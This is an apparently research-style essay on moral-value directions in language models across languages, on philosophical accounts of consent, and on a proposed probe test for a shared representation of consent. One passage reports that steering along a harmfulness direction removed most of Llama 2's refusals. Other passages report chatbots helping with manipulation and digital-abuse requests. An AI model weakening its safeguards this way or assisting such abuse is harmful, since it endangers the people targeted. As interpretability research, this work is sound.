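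Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their scenarios with a standard sentiment score. Loyalty scenarios were more positive than the control scenarios and authority scenarios were more negative, so a single direction for negative wording can't explain all the moral foundations. However, a sentence can describe bad conduct in cheerful words, so the check rules out tone as the explanation better than it rules out disapproval of the conduct.

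Another result suggests that the directions depend heavily on the dataset. Reblitz-Richardson built new directions from 30 published scenarios. Their cosines with the directions for the same foundations from the original sentences were only 0.07 to 0.21. With the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of about 0.41. Five scenarios per foundation give noisy directions, but the style of a dataset may affect them more than the foundation does.

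### The theory's two groups do not appear

Neither study found the theory's split between individualising foundations (care and fairness) and binding ones (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14 models Yu and colleagues studied, but sanctity was separate from them in 12. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models.

The smallest OLMo model's representations partly fit the theory. In the layer described above, loyalty and authority were the most similar pair, with a cosine of 0.33, and fairness was slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). But sanctity clustered with care in 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could not have confirmed the theory in any case. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.10.

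Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for several moral dimensions rather than a single dimension of harm. That seems right for care and sanctity, but loyalty and authority nearly merge, which fits poorly with the theory's list of five foundations. The foundations are also not the main way a model organises moral text. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations without labels, the clusters barely corresponded to the foundations.

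The mismatch may come from the theory as much as from the models. Reblitz-Richardson describes the two groups as validated in surveys across cultures, but Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, which found that the relations between foundations vary considerably between societies. Both studies of models used English text, so they can't show whether a model's moral geometry changes with the language.

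### Seven values in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, had already compared value directions across languages. The seven values were commonsense morality, deontology (judging acts by duties), utilitarianism (judging them by well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. For each value, they took pairs of English texts, such as "I exposed the truth about their employee spreading fake news" and the same sentence with "covered up" in place of "exposed". They translated the pairs into 15 other languages with Google Translate. In each language, the direction for a value is again a difference in average activations, this time between the positive and negative texts.

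A new pair is classified correctly if its positive text lies further along the value's direction than its negative text, so guessing gives 50%. The models came from three families. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, Qwen is strongest in English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ is more balanced across languages. Averaged over the seven values, even the smallest models scored above 65% in every language known or presumed to be in their training text.

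Accuracy varies widely between values. In Chichewa, which is not among Llama 2's listed training languages, the 7B model scored 94% on harmfulness but only 54% on utilitarianism. The harmfulness pairs contrast requests such as writing malicious code with ordinary questions about business, so a few familiar words may be enough to tell them apart. The utilitarianism pairs require a judgment about which of two events is more pleasant.

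Xu and colleagues report three patterns, all of which depend on how much text a model has seen in each language.

The two models gave inconsistent results. In BLOOMZ, the directions for the four rarest languages differed most from the others, whereas in Llama 2, English was the outlier. The Llama 2 result fits poorly with the view that a shared space is built on the dominant language, since English should then lie near the centre.

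Second, unequal training data distorts the relations between languages. Across all language pairs in Llama 2 7B, the similarity of value directions had almost no correlation with how closely related the languages are (−0.04). When Xu and colleagues separated pairs that include English from pairs that don't, the average correlation was 0.77. More closely related languages have more similar value directions, but the special position of English hides this when all pairs are analyzed together.

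The third is one-way transfer. Xu and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if a direction from one language detected a value in a second language at least as well as that language's own direction did. In Llama 2 and Qwen, transfer ran mostly from the dominant languages to the rest, while in BLOOMZ it was more balanced.

This measure favours languages that a model knows well, because a poor direction is easy to outperform. Xu and colleagues checked for this and concluded that performance isn't the only factor, but their figures show that it matters a great deal. In Llama 2 7B, about 55% of transfers from a better-performing language succeeded, compared with 6% from a worse-performing one. In BLOOMZ 7B, the rates were 68% and 33%.

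### How much of the direction is specific to the value

Xu and colleagues' most useful control tests whether the value directions represent only approval. If they did, the direction for fairness would be as similar to the direction for truthfulness as to the direction for fairness in another language. Between English and French, directions for the same value had cosines of 0.92 to 0.95, while directions for different values had cosines of 0.44 to 0.54. The cosines between different values are still high, which in the core-and-offset picture means that a part common to all seven values makes up about half of each direction's squared length.

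A short calculation shows what happens to the other half. Suppose the common part is identical in English and French, and let *s* be the cosine between the value-specific parts in the two languages. For Llama 2 7B,

$$0.54 + 0.46\,s = 0.95, \qquad s \approx 0.89$$

So something specific to each value also carries over, and approval can't be the whole explanation. But that specific part may come from the dataset rather than the value, because translation preserves topic and format as well as moral content. Many of the deontology examples, for instance, state someone's job and then a supposed duty. English and French are also closely related and well represented in these models, so the figures may be lower for other language pairs.

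### Recognising harm without refusing it

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the shared directions affect behaviour. To weaken Llama 2 7B's refusals, they steered it with the harmfulness direction from English text. Across 11 other languages, the share of harmful requests it followed rose from 6% to 94%, close to the 97% reached with directions from each language's own text.

Without steering, however, the 70B version of the model followed none of the harmful requests in English but 27% in Catalan. Its Catalan direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in every test pair, so the activations contained the information even when the model did not refuse. The exact percentage is uncertain because the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases in machine-translated answers, and probably missed some.

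A shared value representation does not guarantee consistent value judgments, or vice versa. A model has a shared representation if the same internal pattern stands for a value in several languages, and its judgments are consistent if it reaches the same verdict in each language.

### Twelve Chinese social values

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, a different group, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), found the same combination with harder cases. They studied 12 Chinese social values, including harmony, freedom, the rule of law, patriotism and integrity. They had a language model write dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds the value and another that favours something else, often personal gain. Two annotators had to approve each item. They then had the dilemmas translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, with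 a human reviewer for each language, for a total of 86,400 items.

The researchers tested two Qwen models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They again computed the value directions as average differences, this time between the two options' activations, and added them in the half of the layers where those activations differed most. Directions from Chinese text raised the models' support for the values in all five other languages tested. The researchers describe this as partial sharing across languages.

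The models' unsteered answers still depended on the language. These are Mistral's average ratings of the options that uphold the values, with the reported change after steering:

| Language | Without steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.6 | +19.9 |
| Japanese | 79.6 | +10.2 |
| English | 88.1 | +3.5 |
| Russian | 91.4 | +1.8 |

The ratings appear to be percentages of the maximum, but one rival method's reported gain would raise Llama's rating above 100, so the exact sizes of the changes may be unreliable.

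In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would help the economy but could damage wildlife habitats. The "freedom" option is to allow them because local governments should be free to choose their own path. Mistral rated how much this resembled its own choice on a scale from 0 to 4, giving 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

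### How the same value can lead to different answers

Suppose a model represents how far the governor's option upholds freedom as $p = 3$, and how far it harms nature as $q = 2$, whatever the language. Its verdict in language $\ell$ is

$$R_\ell = a_\ell\,p - b_\ell\,q$$

and it favours the option if $R_\ell$ is positive. The weights can differ between languages even though *p* and *q* don't:

| | $a_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | Verdict | Verdict after raising *p* by 2 |
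|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Before steering, the model gives opposite answers in the two languages. Steering along the freedom direction moves both answers towards the option that favours freedom, so the direction transfers perfectly. This shows only that the model gives freedom positive weight in each language, not that it gives freedom the same importance relative to other values.

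Mistral's stated reasons fit this account. In Chinese it put nature above growth, and in Russian it stressed the freedom to decide. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and this is a single case the researchers picked to illustrate the effect. The answers may also differ because Mistral understands the Chinese text less well, or because the rating scales aren't quite equivalent, since the Japanese prompt describes 2 and 3 in nearly the same words.

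Reblitz-Richardson's work on dilemmas suggests that models represent both sides of a moral conflict. For each pair of moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish dilemmas between them from neutral text. About 12% of the probe direction's squared length lay in the plane of the two foundations involved, compared with 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations, and the two contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension and not a settled judgment. The first claim is better supported than the second, because a probe can distinguish dilemmas from neutral text without detecting which side the model favours.

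A simpler explanation of the Chinese results is that the directions partly represent general approval. Most of the options that uphold a value are also more public-spirited than the alternatives, so all 12 directions could share a large component for decent behaviour. Adding that component would raise the ratings in every language, even if the model had no shared concept of patriotism or the rule of law. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, a probe for ethical truth also worked on other kinds of truth, so moral directions may even include something as general as "correct".

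The rating task makes this hard to exclude because the model sees only the option that upholds the value, so anything that makes the model more agreeable raises the score.

Xu and colleagues ran several controls in the 2026 study. The directions classified options in new dilemmas with 84% average accuracy, so they don't just reflect the items used to build them. Steering a random selection of layers worked less well than steering the chosen ones. Scores on three groups of general knowledge questions fell by less than half a point, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effects of steering. Steering also made Qwen's free-form answers less harmful on a separate Chinese test, which is the best evidence that it doesn't just make the model more agreeable. On an English test, steering improved accuracy for five of seven values.

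None of these controls separates one value from another. A more direct test would apply the direction for one value to questions about another. If the direction for patriotism raised support for equality as much as the direction for equality did, both would mostly be increasing approval in general. Dilemmas between two respectable values, such as freedom and harmony, would be a stronger test, because a general increase in approval would not favor either side.

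### Whose version of the value

Both multilingual studies translated one set of examples into other languages, so a direction that works in all of them may represent one culture's version of a value. The 2024 study used an English dataset in which "fairness" meant avoiding stereotypes, for example by describing a mother as doing yardwork instead of cooking. In the Chinese study, the "freedom" option in the resort dilemma protects the autonomy of a local government. A reader who thinks of freedom mainly as a limit on government might not recognise this as freedom. If a model applies such a direction in Russian or Spanish, its values are consistent across languages, but partly because it is using one society's interpretation in all of them.

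In 2024, Xu and colleagues acknowledged that translating the data overlooks cultural differences, but said they were asking how models represent a given concept in different languages, not whether cultures agree about it. The 2026 team likewise describes its 12 values as a culturally situated framework rather than a universal one.

This is a fair reply for that narrower question, since translation holds the content fixed. But it also means the results can only show whether a model can follow one interpretation of a value when it is translated into another language, not whether the model knows the interpretation that speakers of that language would give.

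The 2024 study's method might reveal a difference in values when a direction found from English examples misclassifies examples in another language. If those examples are translated, though, the errors could equally come from bad translation or the model's weak grasp of the language, especially one like Chichewa. The test would be more informative with examples that people wrote and labelled independently in languages the model knows well, such as French and Japanese. If the French direction then failed on the Japanese examples but worked on Japanese translations of the French ones, the model would be distinguishing two versions of the value rather than two languages.

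## What the different senses of consent have in common

A patient can consent to an operation, a couple to sex, and a customer to a company's use of their personal data. According to a long political tradition, a government also needs the consent of the people it governs. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether these are four uses of one concept or several concepts that share a name. If a single principle covers all four, some accepted practices must be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives tacit consent as an example. If silence is enough to authorise a government, it should also be enough to enrol someone in a medical trial.

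### Four kinds of consent compared

The wording in this table comes from the 1972 US federal appeals court decision *Canterbury v. Spence*, England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the US Declaration of Independence. The Declaration sets no conditions for valid consent, so the rest of the last column follows John Locke's political theory, which influenced the Declaration.

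| | Surgery | Sex | Data processing | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official wording** | "the informed exercise of a choice" | "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice" | "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" | "the consent of the governed" |
| **Who gives it** | The patient, or a proxy if the patient can't decide | Each partner, never a proxy | The person the data describe, or a parent for younger children online | Each adult, who then accepts majority decisions |
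| **How people express it** | Usually a signature | No set form | A statement or clear action, not silence | An oath, or tacitly by owning land or using the roads |
| **Information needed** | Main risks and alternatives | What the act is and who the partner is | Who will use the data and why | None specified |
| **Withdrawal** | Yes | Yes, at any moment | Yes, as easily as giving it | Tacit consent, by leaving; express consent, generally not |
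| **What defeats it** | Coercion, incapacity, lies about important facts | Force, threats, incapacity, some lies | Pressure, unclear or bundled requests | Force |

Surgery and sex have similar entries in several rows, but consent may have a different purpose in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case in which someone mishears a "yes" as a "no" and goes ahead anyway. A bystander who knows the truth still has strong reasons to intervene if the act is sex, but much weaker ones if it is a beneficial treatment. Mutual willingness is part of the point of sex, whereas a treatment can achieve its purpose despite the misunderstanding.

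### The case for a common core

The simplest unifying account is that consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. Consent is valid only if that person gives it voluntarily, understands enough about the act and is competent to decide. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets out essentially these conditions. Valid consent keeps a surgeon's incision from being a battery and a visit to someone's home from being a trespass, although either act may still be unwise or unkind.

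A single principle can explain some of the differences in the table. For example, how much information a person needs in order to consent could depend on what is at stake. A patient can consent to a routine blood test by holding out an arm, but a risky operation requires a proper explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes medical consent this way, with stricter requirements for interventions that are riskier, more private or more controversial.

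The stakes are only part of the explanation. A buyer can lose a lot of money in a commercial deal, yet the seller usually has no legal duty to disclose every relevant fact or check that the buyer understands. Fairness between the parties may matter more in such deals than the quality of the buyer's decision.

A more serious problem is that consent to government does more than make something permissible. Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* (2004), distinguishes three legal effects, using categories from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. If Bill promises to paint Susan's house, he creates a duty to her. If he transfers property to her, he gives her the power to change other people's legal relations, for instance by deciding who may use it. If he consents to a medical procedure, he only removes the doctor's duty not to touch him.

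Consent to sex and to data processing also removes a duty. But a citizen who consents to a government is supposed to acquire a duty to obey it, and the government gains the power to create further duties by passing laws. Political consent therefore looks more like a promise combined with a transfer of power. This may explain why it is harder to withdraw. A patient who agrees to surgery has no duty to the surgeon to go through with it, whereas someone who makes a promise normally needs the other person's agreement to cancel it.

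### Silence, age and lies

Tacit political consent is a difficult case for the common core even apart from its legal effects. Silence can express consent if people share a convention about what it means, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't object. Locke thought people similarly consent to a government by travelling on its roads. But few travellers know they are agreeing to anything, and most have no easy way to refuse. David Hume compared them to a man who wakes up on a ship and supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

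A defender of the common core can conclude that most governments lack their citizens' consent, or say that people *would* consent if asked under fair conditions. Doctors reason similarly when they presume that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment. That presumption may justify the treatment, but it is a prediction about a choice the patient hasn't made.

Applying consent to groups adds another difficulty. Pozen and Levinson (2026) describe consent as a foundation of both US private law and constitutional democracy, where it becomes collective. A majority of voters can authorise a government that the minority voted against, but a majority of patients on a hospital ward can't authorise an operation on one of them. Locke answered that each person first consents to majority rule, but that raises again the question of when anyone did so.

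Minors seem to fit the core account better, because they may lack the competence to give valid consent. Some jurisdictions treat a minor's consent to sex as "no defense", while others describe the minor as "too young to consent". Westen points out that the legal result is the same. "Consent" means an actual choice in the first phrase and a choice with legal effect in the second.

Competence also depends on the decision. England's age of consent to sex is 16, but a younger child who understands a treatment well enough can sometimes consent to it. The GDPR sets the age for consent to online services at 16 and allows countries to lower it to 13. These rules could all follow from one principle, because understanding a treatment and understanding a sexual relationship require different abilities. That principle doesn't by itself explain why a parent can consent to a child's surgery but nobody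 can consent to sex on a child's behalf. Explaining this difference probably requires an account of what medicine and sex are for.

Deception is the hardest case because the law treats it inconsistently. A person who agrees because of a lie about an important fact isn't properly informed, so the consent should be invalid. Courts generally accept this for surgery and contracts, but Sommers reports in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that only seven US states treat every kind of fraud as invalidating consent to sex.

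Many courts instead distinguish lies about the act itself, called fraud in the factum, from lies about the reasons for agreeing to it, called fraud in the inducement. Passing off a sexual act as a medical examination is the first kind, and lying about being single is the second. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld proposed basing rape law on physical control over one's body, partly to avoid treating sex obtained by lies as rape. *No Way Around Consent* (2013) replies that this principle still relies on consent, so the question of which lies invalidate consent remains.

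### Several concepts or several conceptions

Westen is sometimes a useful ally for people who think that "consent" names several things. Westen's publisher describes the word as covering different, and sometimes mutually exclusive, kinds of event. Besides the contrast between factual and legal consent, his analysis has two further pairs:

- **Attitudinal and expressive.** Consent can be a choice in someone's mind or words and actions that express it. Westen contrasts Canadian law, which used the first meaning, with a Minnesota statute that used the second.
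- **Actual and imputed.** Consent can be a choice that someone made or a legal fiction that treats the person as having made it. Under the old marital rape exemption, the law treated a wife as having agreed to all future sex with her husband.

Confusing these meanings can have terrible results. In a 1992 Texas case, a woman asked an armed intruder to wear a condom, and a grand jury declined to indict him for rape. Westen suggests that the jurors mistook her factual consent, a choice between sex and a worse danger, for legal consent.

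Imputed consent is the easiest sense of consent to give up. In tort law, which covers injuries and other civil wrongs, courts in rare cases deny a claim because of "constructive" consent, even though the person objected. According to LexBlog (2026), the legal scholar Ken Simons wants to abandon this category.

The first chapter of *The Logic of Consent* (Westen, 2004) nevertheless proposes a core concept that connects these meanings, an attitude of factual acquiescence. It requires less than the core described above, because a person can acquiesce under threat or without understanding what will happen. All three pairs also occur within the law of rape, so if Westen is right, the important divisions are not between surgery, sex and politics, and comparing those domains could miss them.

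Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, find a similar division within medicine. Informed consent can mean autonomous authorisation, in which a patient understands a procedure and freely authorises it. It can also mean effective consent, which satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A patient who signs a form without understanding it may give effective consent but no autonomous authorisation. A mature 15-year-old may understand and freely authorise a procedure without giving effective consent. Polls cited in an encyclopedia article titled *Informed Consent* suggest that the distinction matters in practice, because most US physicians took the term to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

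Both analyses are compatible with a distinction John Rawls made in 1971. He argued that people can share the concept of justice while holding different conceptions of it, meaning different principles for deciding what is just. On this approach, the shared concept of consent would be its role in separating permitted acts from wrongful ones, and each domain could have its own conditions for consent. Westen similarly describes consent as one generic concept with several conceptions. But separating permitted acts from wrongful ones is too broad a role to define consent, since an emergency can also make an operation permissible. The shared concept must at least include the idea that the permission comes from the person affected.

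In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use involves endless disputes about their proper use. Consent has some of the features he listed, such as being complex and being used to judge conduct. The disagreement over whether sex requires an explicit "yes" or only the absence of a "no" looks like such a dispute. But there is also lasting agreement about clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even critics of informed consent usually object to imposing a risky, invasive treatment on a competent patient who refuses it. Gallie's account therefore fits borderline cases of consent better than clear ones.

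Alternatively, the senses may have no single feature in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that board games, card games and ball games are connected by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. *Polysemy* (2019) applies this idea to words, arguing that each sense of a word can share attributes with some of the others, even if no attribute is common to all. For example, surgery and data processing both require disclosure, while a promise and political consent both create duties. But almost any two things have something in common, so this account doesn't explain why we call these cases consent and not others.

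### What ordinary people count as consent

Whatever the best theory is, ordinary speakers may use a different concept. Sommers tested this with stories in which someone agrees to a request only because of a deliberate lie. In each story, the liar knows that the truth would have led the person to refuse. Participants in the US then rated from 0 to 100 how far the deceived person had consented:

| Request | Subject of the lie | Average rating |
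|---|---|---|
| Sex | Being married | 77 |
| Elective ankle surgery | Insurance cover | 67 |
| Police search | What the police are looking for | 82 |
| Research study | Its purpose | 73 |
| House purchase | Termites | 73 |

Participants thought the lies were wrong. In the sex scenario, they gave the man's behaviour an average wrongness rating of 85. But they treated whether lying was wrong as a separate question from whether there was consent.

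When Sommers gave the five stories to a nationally representative sample, the differences between domains were not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the domains share one ordinary concept of consent, but only 231 people remained after an attention check, or about 46 per story. Ratings in the earlier samples typically had a standard deviation of 25 to 40 points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

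To test whether participants meant only that the person had said yes, Sommers compared the lie about being married with a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret. Another group had rated the two about equally wrong. The woman agreed to sex in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. People therefore judged consent by more than whether she had agreed, and they saw threats as much more damaging to it than lies.

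A second surgery experiment shows that the effect has limits. During a patient's planned operation, the surgeon also performed one on her foot. The average consent rating was 42 if he had lied about her insurance to get her agreement, and 8 if she had refused. Participants clearly gave some weight to agreement obtained by lying, but 42 is below the midpoint. Asked to vote as jurors, 60% said the deceived patient had suffered battery, compared with 69% for the patient who had refused, a difference that wasn't significant.

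Consent ratings also depended on the type of lie. The average was 26 when a man impersonated his twin brother to have sex with the brother's girlfriend, 46 after a lie about HIV, and 79 after a lie about being married. Sommers suggests that people ask whether a lie concerns the essence of the act, much as courts do when they distinguish fraud in the factum from fraud in the inducement.

Alternatively, people may care about whichever fact matters most to the victim. In one of the stories Sommers used to separate the two explanations, a volunteer lets a professor examine him in front of medical students, mainly so that the students will learn something new. In one version, the professor lies about whether they will. In the other, the professor promises to examine the volunteer's abdomen but examines his ears. Sommers concludes that lies about the act itself undermine consent more, even when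 they matter less to the person. The later *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) reports that one linguistic test of how people describe actions predicted their consent judgments, while another didn't.

Competence affected judgments of consent similarly in three domains. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, told 364 people about someone who agreed to surgery, sex or a police search. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average consent rating was 5.98 for a person who thought the decision through, 6.38 for one who could have but didn't, and 4.78 for one who was incapable of it. The pattern didn't differ significantly between the three domains.

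Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that people have a domain-general concept of valid consent, which depends on having the ability to decide well, not on using it. The conclusion about generality is plausible, but the rating of 4.78 is above the midpoint of 4, so on average participants regarded incapacity as weakening consent without cancelling it. Together with the deception results, this suggests that people apply fairly similar standards to surgery, sex and searches, but not exactly the conditions that philosophers propose. Neither set of domain comparisons included data processing or government.

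### Whether people store related senses together

People could apply similar standards to every kind of consent and still store the senses of the word separately. Psychologists have studied this question with other words, and their results conflict. *Representation of Different Types of Adjectival Polysemy in the Mental Lexicon* describes experiments by Klein and Murphy with phrases such as "daily paper". Participants did better on a phrase after one that used the same sense, such as "liberal paper", than after one that used a different sense, such as "wrapping paper". Klein and Murphy argued that a core meaning shared by both senses would have helped equally in both cases, so any such core must be minimal.

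That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. If each sense has a shared core and a specific part, repeating a sense should still help more than switching to another. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people store only the core, but it can't show that the core is small.

Other experiments suggest that related senses support each other. Klepousniotou and Baum, in *Disambiguating the Ambiguity Advantage Effect in Word Recognition*, found an advantage in recognising words with several related senses, but not words with unrelated meanings. Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero (2008), in *Making sense of word senses*, returned to Klein and Murphy's method and concluded that comprehension depends on how much the senses overlap. If so, senses that overlap only slightly could behave as if people stored them separately, while closely related senses would show a common core.

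*Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* (2022) reports that most studies favour a general, underspecified meaning, and also found that words with related senses don't form a uniform group. Context may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading* (2016) suggests that senses compete when a sentence fully specifies each of them, but that readers may leave the meaning general when it doesn't.

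We can't tell from these experiments how people store "consent". A simple language test gives a hint, because a sentence usually sounds odd if it uses one word in two distant senses at once. "The newspaper fired its editor and blew away in the wind" is strange, whereas "She consented to the operation and to the storage of her records" is natural. "She consented to the operation and to the constitution" sounds less natural, but that may be only because people are seldom asked to consent to one.

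### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about what surgery, sex, data processing and government should share:

| Account | What the senses should share | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | The power to make an act permissible, and the conditions of freedom, information and competence | A condition that matters in one domain but has no counterpart in another |
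| One concept, many conceptions | The same role, but not necessarily the same conditions | A sense in which consent doesn't separate permitted from wrongful acts |
| Westen's conceptions | Acquiescence, whether real or imputed | Differences between domains that his three pairs can't explain |
| Faden and Beauchamp's two senses, extended beyond medicine | Autonomous authorisation in some uses, satisfying institutional rules in others | Authorisation and rule-following that never come apart |
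| Family resemblance | Overlapping features, with none common to all four | A feature that all four share and that explains why they count as consent |
| Essentially contested concept | Some agreed examples, with continuing disputes about the standards | Lasting agreement on the standards |
| Sommers's ordinary concept | Sensitivity to threats, incapacity and lies about the act itself, with less concern about other lies | Large differences between domains in which lies undermine consent |

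Comparing domains is most informative about the common-core and family-resemblance accounts. A better comparison for Westen's account is between a willing patient who says nothing and an unwilling patient who says yes. If the real division is between attitude and expression, the unwilling patient's "yes" should be more similar to an unwilling "yes" to sex than to the willing patient's silent willingness.

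## How to test a model for a common core of consent

Experiments could show whether the four kinds of consent share anything inside a language model, but no published study seems to have located a representation of consent in a model and compared it between domains.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closest to testing for a common core of consent. It gave 14 open models pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The moral pairs differed in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, but the results combine all six. The models used largely the same attention heads to judge moral matters as to judge etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. Removing ten of these heads reduced a model's preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter, whether or not the pair was moral.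 Adding a single direction made the verdicts on every kind of phrase more positive.

The models still distinguished the standards. When they completed a phrase with "is a matter of", their top choice matched the human annotators' standard 81–92% of the time. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or exchanging the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2–11%, and it weakened other verdicts less or not at all. A probe for consent could therefore easily detect a general mechanism for approval and disapproval, and consent may add only a little to that mechanism.

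SAE latents give some hints. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has one for Llama 3.1 8B labeled "terms related to consent in various contexts". Two other labels for the same model mention medical informed consent and "personal information management and consent". These labels are weak evidence that the model represents different kinds of consent separately, because language models wrote them and the latents come from SAEs for three different layers. The latent with the medical label is active on 0.132% of tokens, over four times as often as the general one, so its label is probably too narrow.

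Some of these latents may also respond to spelling. The medical one promotes the fragment "cons" almost as strongly as "consent", and also promotes "consensus". In a small Gemma model, a latent Neuronpedia labels as consent promotes "CONS" and "Consensus" more strongly than "consent". By contrast, a GPT-2 latent on Neuronpedia promotes "permission" about twice as strongly as "consent". It also promotes "authorization" and "approval".

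### Models' judgments about consent

More is known about models' answers. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated one of Sommers's experiments with eight models. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The shop clerk lies about the item in one version, passing off a camera as a bicycle, and about the points in the other.

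People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated consent higher after it, with an average of 4.72 out of 7 compared with 3.68 after the other lie. The eight models' averages were 2.42 and 2.08, and seven of them also rated consent higher after the lie about the points. Their ratings were much lower than people's, and the gap between the two lies was only about a third as large.

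Arbel had each model answer as 202 invented people in separate sessions. Each person saw only one version of the story, so a model's answer to one version couldn't affect its answer to the other. But Sommers published the story in 2020, so the story and its results may have been in the models' training data. The reported *p*-value of 0.035 for seven out of eight is one-sided, and it assumes the models are independent although they were trained on similar text.

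Models and people can weigh information differently too. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), nearly all 19 model configurations gave more weight than people did to whether a patient had known that a habit could cause kidney failure. That study was about responsibility for an illness, but valid consent to treatment also depends on knowing the risks.

Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025), in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, asked five models 100 questions about consent and autonomy in six languages. The questions were disguised requests for help with manipulation, such as how a character could get an elderly parent to change a will. Average grades ranged from 1.39 out of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.56 for GPT-5, and were higher in Hindi and Swahili than in the languages with more training text. The grades measure how readily a model helps someone get around another person's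 consent, not whether it can tell valid consent from invalid. They also depend on the grader, since on a sample of answers GPT-5 graded 0.6 points higher than Gemini, the main judge, and Qwen graded 0.5 points lower.

A model can also treat two cases differently when consent is equally absent in both. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots for messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone against their will. Four almost never refused, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than 90% of the time. But in 300 matched pairs of requests, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often, and Claude 10.8 times as often, when the victim was a partner as when she was a stranger or an acquaintance. Lyu and colleagues chose these pairs mainly from kinds of request that the models had already complied with, so the ratios don't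 describe ordinary use.

None of these results shows whether a model has one representation of consent. Suppose one direction detects threats in medical stories and lowers the consent rating by 2 points, while an unrelated direction does the same in stories about sex. The ratings would match, but changing the first direction would have no effect on the stories about sex. Conversely, ChatGPT may represent a wife's lack of consent and a stranger's identically, but give it less weight when a request is about a wife.

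### Building the scenarios

The test below is a proposal. It needs many pairs of short scenarios in which someone says yes both times, but only one yes is valid:

| Domain | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Ruth signs the form, knowing that her doctor will keep treating her if she refuses. | Ruth signs the form, knowing that her doctor will stop treating her if she refuses. |
| Sex | Lena, 30, says yes to her date, who has offered her a lift home. | Lena, 30, says yes to her date, who has hidden her phone and keys. |
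| Data | Omar shares his location with his employer, who made this optional. | Omar shares his location with his employer, who made this a condition of being paid. |
| Government | The islanders vote to join the kingdom, whose navy has gone home. | The islanders vote to join the kingdom, whose navy is aiming at the port. |

All four invalid versions involve pressure, so a probe trained on them might detect only pressure. Other pairs should use lies, missing information or a person who is too ill or drunk to decide. If a probe trained on threats detects valid consent, it should also work on these pairs. The test is weakest for government, where only force clearly invalidates consent.

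Most pairs should avoid the word "consent", and the invalid versions in different domains should share as few words as possible. Native speakers should write new scenarios in each language instead of translating one set. Human annotators should check every pair. Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate 242 pairs without knowing each pair's intended category, and kept the 227 that met strict rules for agreement. For consent, annotators could also rate how harmful, legal and admirable each version is.

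The number of training pairs also matters. Reblitz-Richardson trained moral probes with 2,049 parameters on only 32 pairs each, and so retrained every probe on 200 random resamples of its pairs to check that its direction was stable. A study of consent should run the same check before comparing directions between domains.

### Training and comparing the probes

The researcher trains a probe in each domain and tests it in the other three, then trains one on all four domains together. To predict the results, suppose the difference between valid and invalid consent in each domain is the core-and-offset vector from before, with a core of length 3 and an offset of length 4. A second model, for comparison, has no core, and its four differences are perpendicular vectors of length 5.

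Suppose everything else in the activations is random, with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. If a probe's direction separates the average valid scenario from the average invalid one by a distance $\Delta$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With enough training data, the scores would be:

| Test | With a core | Without a core |
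|---|---|---|
| Train and test in one domain | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Train in one domain, test in another | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Train on all four, test in each | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Train on three, test in the fourth | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Remove the joint probe's direction, then train in one domain and test in another | 0.34 | 0.30 |

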